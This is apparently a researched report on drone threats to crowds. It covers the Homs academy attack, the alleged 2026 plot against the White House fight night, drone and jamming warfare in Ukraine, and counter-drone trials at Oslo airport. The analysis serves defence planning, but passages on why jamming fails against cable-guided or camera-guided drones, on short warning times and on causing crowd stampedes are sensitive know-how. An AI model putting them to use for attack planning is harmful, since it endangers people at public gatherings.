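Syria's health ministry first announced 80 dead and about 240 wounded in the Homs attack, then raised the toll to 89 dead, including 31 women and five children, and 277 wounded. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, counted more than 120 dead. The government had a motive to understate its military losses, while the Observatory relies on a network of contacts whose reports outsiders cannot always check. By either count, it was one of the deadliest drone attacks on a gathering.

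The Syrian army blamed "terrorist organisations" with foreign backing but did not name one, and no group claimed the attack at the time. Suspicion fell on the armed opposition in the north-west, which government forces began to bombard within hours. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the strongest group there, had a dedicated drone unit and made some of its own drones, according to Paterson and Khalil. It may therefore have had the means, but this does not show that it was responsible. The group led the overthrow of the government in December 2024, so neither the old authorities nor the new ones are neutral witnesses.

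Nobody has publicly established how the drones were steered. If somebody flew them from close by, defenders could have detected and jammed the control link. If they came from opposition territory, they probably followed a programmed route, and defenders would have needed radar and some way of interfering with satellite navigation or shooting the drones down. It is also unclear from public accounts what defences the academy had, but any it had did not protect the courtyard.

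The Homs attack took place during a civil war in which armed groups had years to practise with drones, so it is poor evidence of what a few people in a peaceful country could do. But it shows how much harm drones can do directly to a dense crowd in the open.

### Washington, June 2026

The Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) staged UFC Freedom 250, an evening of mixed martial arts fights, on the South Lawn of the White House on 14 June, President Trump's 80th birthday. Thousands of guests attended, and thousands more watched on large screens in a nearby park.

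The criminal case began four days before the fights, when a mother in Danville, Ohio, called the police about the gun purchases and online activity of her 19-year-old son, Tycen Proper, according to WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026). Officers visited the house late that night. Proper had spent about $3,000 of his graduation money on camping gear, food, armour plates, a shotgun, a rifle and ammunition. He had told his parents he was leaving that weekend to meet people he knew online.

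Investigators interviewed him the next day and searched his phone. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*, which summarizes the complaints, says he described a plan to set off explosives carried by small drones to force the guests to evacuate. Members of the group would then shoot at chosen people in the fleeing crowd. The alleged targets included the president, the vice president, Israel's prime minister and Elon Musk. Proper reportedly said the purpose was to "jumpstart" a revolution.

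#### The charges

Prosecutors announced the first five arrests on 16 June. The FBI arrested William Falkner in Washington state on 19 June and Jordan Rincker in Missouri on 21 June, according to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*. An eighth man, Chandler Scaggs of West Virginia, was arrested in July.

On 9 July a grand jury in Columbus, Ohio, indicted all eight on two counts, replacing the earlier complaints. The first is conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. The second is conspiracy to commit murder on federal territory and to murder a federal official, which can carry a life sentence. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies* notes that an indictment contains only allegations and that all the defendants are presumed innocent.

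Proper and Scaggs pleaded not guilty on 16 July, and Judge Edmund Sargus scheduled their trial to begin on 14 September, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot*. Courts often postpone the first trial date in conspiracy cases with many defendants, so the trial may not have started then.

#### Could the group have carried it out?

It is unclear from the court records how close the men came to being able to act, according to the Associated Press story *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House* (2026). The evidence about the guns is much stronger than the evidence about the drones.

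Agents found rifles, pistols, a shotgun and body armour in several homes, and thousands of rounds of ammunition at Proper's. Some of the men had also begun travelling. Bryan Roa set out from California by car, but the car broke down, according to prosecutors. Scaggs lost contact with Proper when police arrested Proper, and then allegedly arranged a ride to Washington with another member instead.

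The drones in the alleged Washington plot were mostly claims made in messages. Abraham Alvarez, the alleged leader, wrote that he had one and was working on more. Falkner wrote that the group had five. *Justice Department charges two more in alleged plot to attack White House*, a CNN report by Lybrand and Rabinowitz, notes that the complaint against Falkner does not say he had any drones or explosives. Alvarez had given Rincker money and a 3D printer and introduced him to the others as "our manufacturer". Rincker told agents that he did not know how to build drones, had no explosives and had been lying to the group to keep the money and the printer.

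The plan also needed more people than it seems to have had. One message called for five teams of three. About 20 people took part in the chats, but prosecutors have charged eight. Another message asked members to contribute to a fund of $1,300 for all the drones and explosives. According to AP, three of the eight told investigators that they did not mean to use violence themselves. Proper said that others would do the shooting, Michael Thomas saw himself as a planner and adviser, and Roa said he had meant to attend as a protester. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because suspects have good reason to say such things after an arrest. Rincker's claim that he could not build drones is a little stronger, because it fits with what agents found. They seized printers, guns and armour from his home and storage unit, and the Justice Department's list of the items includes neither a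 finished drone nor explosives.

Some of the later evidence made the drone plan look more serious. Falkner had experience building and flying drones, according to the Justice Department, and he allegedly sent messages urging the others to buy models that the police could not jam. Before that detail came out, DroneXL had judged from the first five complaints that the drones were the least developed part of the plot. The alleged advice suggests that he was thinking about counter-drone defences, but not that he had a way round them. In the same messages, he boasted that he could control more than 40 drones by himself.

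An attack with several explosive drones on 14 June looks unlikely. A shooting by some of the men is easier to imagine, since they had the weapons and at least one had started driving. Matthew Quinn, deputy director of the Secret Service, said the event "was never at risk" because of the investigators' work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But he also said some people allegedly involved were still at large, and three of the eight men now under indictment were free on the night of the fights.

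A trial may never settle whether the drones would have worked, because a jury could convict all eight men without deciding that. DroneXL argues that prosecutors still have to prove the drones were real, but conspiracy law punishes an agreement to commit a crime and the steps taken towards it. The steps that the US attorney, Dominick Gerace, relies on are the weapons, the travel plans and the search for printers.

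#### What the drones would have met

The defences around the White House that evening are mostly secret. Altman (2026) reports in *Alleged Plot On White House UFC Fight Puts Drone Threat* that federal law bans private drones over the capital and that the event had the same federal security rating as the Super Bowl. He infers that the authorities had equipment to detect drones and jam their signals, though the Secret Service declined to discuss it with him. The inference is safe, because the Secret Service had jammed a drone at the Army–Navy game six months earlier. There was no armed drone to stop on 14 June, so the evening did not test the defences.

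Altman compares the alleged plot with Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. The comparison holds in one respect, because a drone launched from nearby leaves little time to respond in either case. But a state at war organised the Ukrainian operation.

The complaints also allege that Rincker passed on to others what investigators believe was a proposal by Alvarez to attack a World Cup match in Missouri in early July, according to Lybrand and Rabinowitz. It seems to have been no more than a proposal. If the allegation is true, at least one person was considering a deliberate attack on the tournament, which the 1,600 detections and 700 seizures would not have revealed.

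### The harm a crowd's flight can do

A drone directly harms only the people near where it explodes or falls, though such direct harm killed dozens in Homs. When a crowd runs, people hundreds of metres away can be hurt on stairs, at gates and against barriers, even if they never saw the drone.

A crowd can flee in panic without a terrorist attack. In June 2017 thousands of football fans were watching the Champions League final on a big screen in Turin's Piazza San Carlo when a gang of robbers used pepper spray. People took it for a terrorist attack and fled. More than 1,500 were injured, many cut by broken glass or trampled, and at least two women later died of their injuries. The setting was much like a World Cup fan festival.

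The alleged Washington plan combined the two kinds of harm. As Altman points out, the drones did not have to be accurate or cause much damage, because they were meant to frighten people into moving. This weakens one argument for doubting the plot. The group may well have been unable to build a drone that could hit a chosen target, but an explosion anywhere near the guests might have started an evacuation.

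A security team that destroys a drone over the stands removes the direct danger, but the loud bang may set off a rush even if the debris injures nobody. Interception far from the crowd avoids this, as does a quiet landing by protocol takeover, but both require early detection. Protocol takeover does not work on a radio-silent drone, and interception far from the crowd is impossible if nobody notices the drone until it is overhead.

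A crowd's rush to leave can also make evacuation the wrong response. The NFL's practice of stopping play but leaving spectators seated is less of a weakness than it looks, because rushing 70,000 people out could easily injure more of them than a hobbyist's camera drone would. At some venues, it may be safer to move people under a roof or keep them seated. Staff need to settle this before the event, because they will have about a minute to decide.

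Spectators cannot tell one drone from another either. Before the White House fights, Tara McLeese, who heads the Secret Service's Washington field office, said that police drones would be overhead and asked people to report any drone they saw. This advice is sensible because it gives people something to do other than run, but some of the reports will be about police drones.

### Are such plots becoming more common?

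Paterson and Khalil write in their brief that the number of violent plots using drones "has increased sharply over the past five years", but they give no total, yearly numbers or rule for what counts as a plot. The Lowy Institute's press release for the brief, *Extremists are weaponising drones and governments need to adapt fast*, repeats the claim, also without a number.

The brief names three cases from 2016 to 2020 and seven from 2021 to 2025. The first three are Caracas in 2018, the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, where the gunman had scouted his targets with a drone, and an incident at a Pennsylvania power station in 2020. In 2021 insurgents attacked the Iraqi prime minister's home with drones. In 2023 British police arrested a doctoral student for building a drone for Islamic State. In 2024 US authorities foiled plots against the Phoenix Pride parade and a Nashville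 power station, and a man used a drone for reconnaissance before trying to kill Donald Trump. Police in Belgium and in Queensland, Australia, made arrests in 2025.

The later five-year period had seven cases and the earlier one had three, but these numbers are very small. If the true rate had not changed, each of the ten cases would be equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of seven or more falling in the later one would be 176 in 1,024, or about 17 per cent. The table repeats the calculation with stricter rules for which cases to include.

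| Cases included | 2016–2020 | 2021–2025 | Chance of so large a rise if the rate had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those named in the brief | 3 | 7 | 17% |
| Without the two in which drones served only for scouting | 2 | 6 | 14% |
| Also without Caracas and the attack in Iraq, the work of defectors and insurgents | 1 | 5 | 11% |

The later period has more cases under every rule, which supports the rise Paterson and Khalil claim, but no split is lopsided enough to rule out chance. The calculation also favors their claim by treating the list as complete. They chose the cases as illustrations, and recent ones are easier to find and remember. The list omits Homs, the deadliest attack of its kind, although it includes the attack in Iraq. However, the brief also mentions a 2022 FBI warning about several domestic plots that it does not list individually, and counting those would make the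 rise look steeper.

The brief states that drone use by domestic extremists has risen "over the years", but it cites a report from October 2016, which cannot document the past five years. The brief also describes hundreds of unexplained flights over nuclear sites and military bases, but notes that these have no clear link to extremists. The Australian Federal Police, which has an interest in the subject, funded the project, though outside reviewers commented on the brief.

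A rise remains likely, since drones have become cheaper and far more people own one, but the brief's evidence doesn't show how steep it is or support the word "sharply". The ten cases it lists are more useful for showing what kind of threat drones pose. Four involved a public gathering, and armed drones flew near one only in Caracas. None of the descriptions mentions a drone that steered itself or used a cable. Paterson and Khalil list AI-assisted navigation among the technologies that make weaponised drones easier to build, but they also write that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, test facilities and specialist knowledge. They expect domestic groups to fall short of what armies can do.

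### Prevention before the drone flies

In five of the ten cases, police made arrests before an attack, as they did in Washington. Paterson and Khalil do not explain how the police learned of those five plots, but the Washington case shows why early information is valuable. Officials at the World Cup had roughly 90 seconds to decide what to do about a drone, while the call from Ohio gave investigators four days, which they used to search phones and homes in several states. They could do this regardless of whether the drones would have been steered through a control link, a cable or a computer.

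Investigators apparently needed the tip from Proper's parents. According to the complaint against Falkner, that was how they first learned of the plot, although some members had been in contact since March. The group had moved its planning to encrypted apps, and its alleged messages about drones and maps came to light only after agents had Proper's phone. About 20 people were in the chats, so many relatives and friends might have noticed something. Far fewer people would have reason to report someone who lived and planned alone and bought little.

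Publicity created another difficulty. Kash Patel, the FBI director, announced the case on social media on 16 June, while suspects were still free. Quinn said the Secret Service had chosen not to "leak" it. Falkner allegedly sent a contact a news article about the arrests, wrote "My boss got picked up", and noted that the article didn't mention him. The FBI arrested him three days after the announcement.

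## Ukraine: what jamming achieves against drones that need no radio link

No public record shows a radio-silent drone at the World Cup, in Caracas or in the alleged Washington plot, though one of the Washington defendants allegedly urged the others to buy models that police could not jam. In Ukraine, soldiers and police face radio-silent drones every day. Each army jammed the other's drones so heavily that both looked for ways to fly without a radio link. Their experience is the best public evidence of what a radio-based defence can still stop.

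Most of that evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap and usually meant for a single attack. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Russia made about two million of them in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington.

### How jamming drove pilots away from radio

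In 2022 and 2023, most Russian FPV drones were controlled by radio, and most of Russia's heavier attack drones used satellite navigation. Ukrainian companies built jammers against both. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, the jamming worked so well that Russian developers had to find alternatives.

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and counted its flights. He reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43 per cent of the drones the team launched hit the intended target, and that enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. If the jammed drones would otherwise have done as well as the rest, the team would have succeeded in 62 per cent of its flights without jamming (43 of every 69).

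Success fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when counting the missions the team turned down because it expected jamming, bad weather or a technical fault. This is one team's record, but in the summer of 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters a similar range for manually flown drones, 30 to 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

Ukrainian jammers also grounded Ukraine's own drones. Jajcay's team sometimes could not take off for hours while the jammers were on, and it lost about 3 per cent of its flights because nobody had warned it of the jamming. Stadiums have a smaller version of this problem because police fly their own drones there.

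Russia's first answer to jamming was the fibre-optic drone. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates its first large-scale use to August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. The troops depended on a single supply road, and Russian pilots attacked the vehicles on it with drones that no jammer could affect. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did and withdrew in March 2025. A Ukrainian medic who served there said, "Our logistics just collapsed," though the drones were one of several causes of the retreat.

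Ukraine then copied the idea. Its defence ministry delivered 352,000 fibre-optic drones between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026).

The next response to jamming was a drone that still used a radio link, but for less of the flight. The pilot flies it towards the target and marks the target on the video, and the drone then follows that image by itself even if the link fails. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a Ukrainian pilot who hit what looked like a tank 20 km away and said there was "absolutely no way" to do it without this help.

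Until the pilot marks the target, these drones use a radio link that a receiver can detect and a jammer can break. After that, jamming comes too late. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, reports that software could once lock on to a target from about 300 m and now does so from an average of 1 km in combat. At 15 m/s a drone covers that last kilometre in 67 seconds. A jammer beside the target has to reach beyond the lock-on distance to break the link in time.

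In 2026, Ukraine's drones steered themselves for a longer part of the flight. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), camera guidance spread through Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025 and its longer-range ones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, says these newer drones have a range of 30 to 200 km and reports that analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. In September a defence source told Janes, a military information publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one such model in three months, mostly with AI guidance.

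Drones that find, choose and attack targets with no human involved still seem to be rare or absent. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews, reports that neither side has fielded them. However, in PERF's *What America can learn from Ukraine about the danger posed by drones* (2025), Chuck Wexler describes leading a group of American police leaders to a military research institute in Kyiv in autumn 2025. They learned there that some captured Russian drones appeared to have no communications for navigation or targeting, and to choose targets themselves. Both accounts could be right if Russia was only testing such drones. In IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026), CSIS researcher Kate Bondar says that software for drones that cooperate exists, but that commanders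 fear the mistakes it could make.

### How many drones have left the radio behind

Estimates of the share of drones controlled by cable differ by a factor of four, partly because they measure different things. In January 2026 Serhii Melnyk, a Ukrainian military analyst, told Ukrainska Pravda that cable-controlled drones made up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front. Tatarigami, the founder of the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight, put the share at 60 per cent of Russian FPV drones, but only in certain key sectors. Euromaidan Press cites that figure and also writes that most Russian FPV drones now use cable, but the figure does not support this because it covers only those sectors.

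In 2025 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv reported that the Russian forces facing it still flew mainly radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained pilots for cable drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) puts the share of cable drones at 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia, but it gives no source, and most other accounts put Russia ahead.

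By a rough estimate, most Ukrainian FPV drones still fly by radio. If Ukraine makes three million FPV drones a year, the 352,000 without a radio link delivered in about six months would be 23 per cent of output over that period. If it makes 4.5 million a year, the figure the Australian Army Research Centre gives, they would be 16 per cent.

Nobody publishes a comparable share for AI-guided drones. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. Successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold during 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, but the ministry does not give the starting number.

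Onboard guidance costs less than optical cable. A guidance module used by some 20 brigades costs between $50 and $100, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. A radio FPV drone can cost as little as $350, so the module adds between a seventh and just under a third to that price. The price of 50 km of optical cable rose from about $300 to about $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). Most units fly 15 to 25 km and need less cable, and Ukraine is still buying fibre-optic drones. In less than four months of 2026 it delivered 92 per cent as many as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026), after the ministry agreed to let contract prices follow the cost of cable.

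### How much onboard guidance helps

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Success meant reaching a "reasonable radius" of the target, and the people interviewed included manufacturers. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, which fits only a starting rate near 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the gain would be at least sevenfold. The head of a company that makes the modules told IEEE Spectrum that they improve success by up to four times.

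Smaller counts from users are more mixed. In one early test all of the first ten launches hit, according to RBC-Ukraine, but another brigade succeeded with only about half of its first 20 strikes. Twenty strikes are too few for a precise estimate, since a true success rate anywhere from roughly 27 to 73 per cent would fit that result. This range includes the 43 per cent that Jajcay's team achieved without guidance.

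The defence ministry ran a more controlled test in 2026. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to hit a moving armoured vehicle while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Two hits were enough to pass, and six manufacturers passed. A system that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing. If all seven were that unreliable, the chance of six or more passing would be 8 in 128, or about 6 per cent, so most are probably better than that. The ministry mentions no jamming, smoke or disguise in the test.

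Good figures for fibre-optic drones are harder to find. Army Technology, a trade site, repeats a report that as many as 80 per cent miss their targets, but does not say who did the count.

| Source | How the drone was guided | Reported success | Stake of whoever gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | Pilot by radio | 43% of flights launched | Flew the drones, and now advises NATO armies against them |
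| GZERO Media | Pilot by radio | 30–50% | Ukrainian official |
| CSIS | Pilot by radio, then autonomous navigation | 10–20%, then 70–80% | Officials who use the drones and companies that sell them |
| RBC-Ukraine, first test | Onboard guidance at the end | 10 of 10 | Ukrainian test data |
| RBC-Ukraine, second brigade | Onboard guidance at the end | About 10 of 20 | Fights with the modules |
| Army Technology | Pilot by cable | As low as 20% | Unknown |

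The figure from the brigade that relies on the modules is much lower than the one from interviews that included manufacturers. Onboard guidance clearly helps under heavy jamming, because a drone that would otherwise crash can keep flying, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Weather, disguise and tangled cables

Some limits apply to small drones regardless of how they navigate. Jajcay's team could not fly in strong wind, rain, snow or fog. Few of its drones had cameras that worked in the dark, and Ukrainian winter nights last 14 hours. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them taking off.

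Drones that steer by camera can also fail to recognise what they see. Snow can change the ground so much that software no longer recognises it. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that after Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian air bases, the Russians repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them to confuse image recognition. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted. An engineer quoted by RBC-Ukraine called reliable recognition of people on foot "extremely difficult".

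CSIS says in its summary that AI can see through decoys and camouflage, but its main text lists camouflaged targets, fast-moving targets and bad weather among the problems that slow the technology down. The main text agrees better with what the officer saw.

These failures protect a hidden tank more than they would a stadium, which is large, brightly lit and always in the same place. Weather also protects festivals less, because organisers prefer to hold them on calm, dry days.

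Cable can snag on any obstacle, and a pilot who circles or doubles back may tangle it and lose the drone. Several pilots Jajcay knew refused to use cable. Troops also complain that its quality varies between batches, according to Ukrainska Pravda. A city centre has more trees, masts and overhead wires to catch a cable than open farmland does, but cable-guided drones have still reached Ukrainian cities.

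### Is radio-based defence obsolete?

People who run or sell jammers say jamming still works. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, says in Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems* that Ukraine's jamming stops more than half of the enemy's aerial targets. One Ukrainian regiment reported jamming 696 drones in 19 days, 646 of them FPV drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days*. That is about 37 a day, and it shows that many Russian drones still depend on radio. The regiment did not say how many it failed to stop, and Russia launches some 10,000 FPV drones a day along the front.

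The head of Kvertus, a Ukrainian jammer manufacturer, says in Novyny.LIVE's *Why electronic warfare support systems take off in 2026* that fibre-optic drones did not replace radio-controlled ones in 2025. He concedes that simple jammers now work over much shorter distances because drones switch frequencies and resist interference better.

Adams argues in *The Reports of My Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated* that jamming is still useful at civilian events. He protected Super Bowls for the FBI and now works for DroneShield, which sells detection and jamming equipment. He points out that the vast majority of hobby and commercial drones are still flown by remote control, and that jamming satellite navigation can stop a radio-silent drone that follows coordinates. He accepts that radio equipment does not work against fibre-optic drones or drones that navigate by their own sensors, and recommends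 other sensors and physical interception against them.

Captain Ihor Shuty, who commands a Ukrainian jamming company, takes the opposite view. In Dragoman's *The "Waiters" Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out*, a translation of a Ukrainian article, he says that jamming from the trenches is definitively dead and that the forward edge now has no cover at all. He said much the same a year earlier in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, that time blaming fibre-optic drones.

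Shuty's newer reasons are mostly about supply. Drones have made it so dangerous to move near the front that soldiers can hardly bring in jammers and fresh batteries, and they have had to move the larger jammers and their generators out of range. He also says that cable drones are still not Russia's main strike drone, and that Russian drones with AI guidance appear only occasionally 20 to 30 km behind the front. He disagrees with Skoretskyi less than it seems, because he is describing the trenches, while Skoretskyi's figure covers aerial targets in general.

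The collapse of trench jamming is a poor guide to how jammers would do at a stadium, which has mains power, good roads and nobody shelling the antennas. Adams is also right about the flights police normally see. But hobbyists' habits are a poor basis for predicting what the rare person who plans an attack will do, because that person picks a drone with the police in mind. Skoretskyi makes this point himself when he says that Ukraine's success with jamming forces the Russians to change their drones. Radio equipment is worth having at a stadium because it deals with almost every drone that turns up, but a city that buys nothing else would have no way of noticing a drone that emits no radio signal.

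### What defenders turned to

Sutea finds no single answer to fibre-optic drones and lists shotguns, barriers, radar, acoustic sensors and experimental AI detection, all of which Ukraine uses at once. Ukraine's acoustic system, Zvook, detects the sound of approaching aircraft and sends the data to the armed forces' shared situational awareness platforms. According to CSIS, software now does 99 per cent of the work people used to do in analysing sound and text for intelligence. According to IEEE Spectrum, one Ukrainian manufacturer links its interceptors to radars that detect large Russian attack drones, which are far bigger than FPV drones, from 12 to 16 km away.

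Interceptor drones have spread fastest. Shuty says they mainly targeted reconnaissance aircraft in 2024 and now also target fibre-optic drones. Interceptors shot down about 30 per cent of the attack drones during a Russian attack on 13 and 14 May 2026. The Kyiv Independent reports that one widely used type costs around $2,300, while the drones it destroys cost at least $35,000 each.

Soldiers have also gone back to simpler defences. Behind the front line, shotguns are replacing assault rifles because they are better at hitting a small drone in flight. Drivers weld cages round their vehicles and trust these more than the jammer on the roof. A report by the British defence institute RUSI, quoted by the trade site Unmanned Airspace, found netting, bar armour and short-range jammers everywhere on the Russian side, where infantry training includes shooting at drones.

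Another method is to go after the pilots. Shuty says that Ukrainian jammers now hardly reach the areas where Russian camera drones fly, so the main way to stop the drones is to find and destroy their launch positions. American police also go after the pilot, but peacefully, by driving to the person with the controller.

Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, is 25 miles (40 km) from the Russian border, about the longest distance at which Ukrainian units fly fibre-optic drones. According to PERF, Wexler saw netting around many of the city's public areas when he visited. The netting is meant to protect residents from drones, including those that send no signal. Shuty describes nets over streets and roads near the front as expensive, very laborious and not always effective, but still necessary. Nets work without a sensor or a decision, regardless of how the drone steers. But they must be in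 place over every spot where people gather before the drone arrives.

A government can also make the event smaller. Russia held its Victory Day parade in Moscow on 9 May 2026 under a ceasefire arranged by the United States, without the usual tanks or important foreign guests, and broadcast it 20 minutes late. The Kyiv Independent attributes these precautions to Ukraine's ability to hit heavily defended targets around the capital. Russia has also restricted mobile internet, which annoyed the public and had no apparent effect on the drones. At a stadium, a similar restriction would mainly stop spectators from reaching their families and the emergency services.

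### Operation Spider's Web and drones launched nearby

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that trucks had carried deep into Russia. The drones took off near the bases, one of which, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The security service said that 117 drones took part and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. President Zelensky said that planning took a year and a half.

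Russia's border radars and long-range missiles were of no use against drones launched from behind them. Something similar happens on a small scale along the front every day. Shuty says attack drones land beside roads and on roofs and wait for a vehicle to pass, so careful drivers first send a camera drone to check the route for them.

Closing the airspace out to 5.6 km from a stadium gives no warning of a drone that takes off inside that boundary. World Cup officials had about 90 seconds to decide, and a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 1.35 km in that time. At that speed, a drone launched from any closer would arrive before the 90 seconds were up, even if a sensor detected it at takeoff.

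The smaller distance helps the police in one way, by leaving them less ground to watch. A circle with a radius of 1.35 km covers 5.7 km², about one seventeenth of the closed zone. For a drone at 30 m/s, the circle grows to 23 km², nearly a quarter of the zone. Officers can check car parks, roofs and parked lorries in the smaller circle before the gates open and patrol it during the match. This needs no counter-drone equipment and works as well against cable-guided or self-steering drones as against radio-controlled ones.

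The operation was far beyond any of the plots of the past decade. A national intelligence agency ran it, with money and time that the eight men charged over the White House fights did not have. It is good evidence that distance from a front line or a border is no protection, but much weaker evidence of how likely such an attack on a crowd is.

### What carries over to a stadium

Wexler came back from Ukraine convinced that the United States would soon face the same danger. Fibre-optic drones would be just as undetectable to radio receivers there, and protocol takeover would have no radio signal to imitate. Warning times would also be short. At a stadium they may be even shorter than in Ukraine, which has observers and sensors spread over hundreds of kilometres, while a stadium has a few on nearby roofs.

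Even a drone flown by radio may use a camera to guide itself over the last stretch, so jamming it once it is close may not stop it. Teams therefore have reason to act early, but this is hard for officers who know that nearly every drone they see belongs to someone taking pictures.

Ukraine's countermeasures are much harder to transfer to public events. Large parts of the country's airspace are closed because of the war, as PERF points out, so police and soldiers can fire at what they see. Shotguns work over a field road, but over a stand with 70,000 people the shot and wreckage would fall on the spectators. Ukrainians accept falling debris because the drone would otherwise explode where its pilot wants it to.

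Ukraine also tolerates a number of failures that a stadium could not. On 13 and 14 May its air force shot down or suppressed 1,473 of 1,567 attack drones, or 94 per cent, an excellent result that still left 94 drones unstopped. A stadium would probably face one or two. The drones in Ukraine were large and long-range, and the defenders had far more than a minute's notice, so a stadium should not expect the same success rate against a small drone launched nearby.

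Nets might be usable at some parts of public events. Organisers could cover a queue at a gate or a fan zone, as Kharkiv covers public places, as long as the supports did not block the way out. Netting a whole stadium bowl would be a large construction project, and festival layouts change every year.

Ukraine's soldiers and police also have more experience, having defended against drones for years, under attack almost every night. The Coast Guard's operators, many of them new to the job, covered two of the 11 World Cup areas. Ukraine's crews learn from their failures within days, while an American team may never face an armed drone.

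An attacker at a public event would also have fewer drones than an army. Russia's cable drones depend on a huge supply of optical fibre from China, which shipped 328,000 miles of it to Russia in August 2025 alone, according to Euromaidan Press, which cites *The Washington Post*. A quarter of the drones in Jajcay's unit never left the ground. An army that loses half its drones to faults, wind and bad aim can send more, but a small group with three or four cannot.

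The need for skilled pilots used to protect the public in the same way, but this is changing. Jajcay says that a highly proficient FPV pilot needs months of training, and Russia reached only 16 per cent of its target in a four-month drive to recruit students as drone operators. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. But they learn on equipment that an arms industry has built and tested, and a group like the one in the Washington case would have had to obtain or make such equipment itself.

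## Trials and exercises: how well a drone that sends no signal can be found

Controlled trials give clearer evidence than the war in Ukraine of how well radar, cameras and microphones find a drone. Trial organisers know where the drone was at every moment, so they can count what the sensors missed, while armies publish few error rates.

### Oslo airport, September 2021

INTERPOL and the Norwegian police ran one of the few trials with public scores, over three days at Oslo's Gardermoen airport. More than 2,025 aircraft took off and landed during the trial. Manufacturers brought and operated 17 counter-drone systems. Police pilots made 52 flights with ordinary DJI drones while observers sat beside the system operators and recorded their screens. Analysts then spent about four months comparing the recordings with the drones' flight logs.

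INTERPOL (2022) published a scoring table but chose no winner. A system earned 50 points for detecting the drone and 50 for placing it within 100 m of its true position. It earned 25 points each for showing the drone's speed, height, direction, past route and pilot's position. The drone's maker, model and serial number were worth 10 points each. A system lost 3 points for each false alarm and 3 to 7 each time it lost track of the drone, and it lost more points the longer it took to find the drone. The companies have code names, so readers cannot tell which company earned which score.

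The radar test is the most relevant to a drone that sends no signal. Four systems took part, one at a time and in the rain, and they detected the drone on all 11 flights that have a published score. The first detection came between 17 and 106 seconds into the flight, with a median of 65 seconds. These times include take-off and climb, so they are longer than a radar needs once a drone is within range.

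False alarms were common. Three of the four systems raised 25 in 57 minutes of flying, or about 26 an hour, and someone at a stadium would have to check each one. This count leaves out the fourth system because its penalties are probably a copying error. They are identical to another system's on all three flights and do not add up to its own total.

INTERPOL's closing comparison understates radar's score. It gives radio detectors an average of 253 points a flight, systems with several sensors 249 and radar 223. But the radar average is the total divided by 15 flights, and the results list only 11. Dividing by 11 gives 304, the highest of the three, even though a radar cannot earn the 55 points for maker, model, serial number and pilot's position. The flights and drones differed between tests, so this does not prove that radar is the best sensor.

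The test was also easier than a stadium would be. The drone in the radar test was a professional model, far larger than a 250-gram camera drone, and an airport is flat and open. INTERPOL warns that glass-fronted buildings, skyscrapers and other transmitters can severely reduce a system's range in a city, and that most tests take place in the countryside or in partly built-up areas. The manufacturers' staff had nine hours to set up, and some needed longer. The organisers attributed this mainly to the companies' eagerness to show their products and "a large amount of unjustified optimism".

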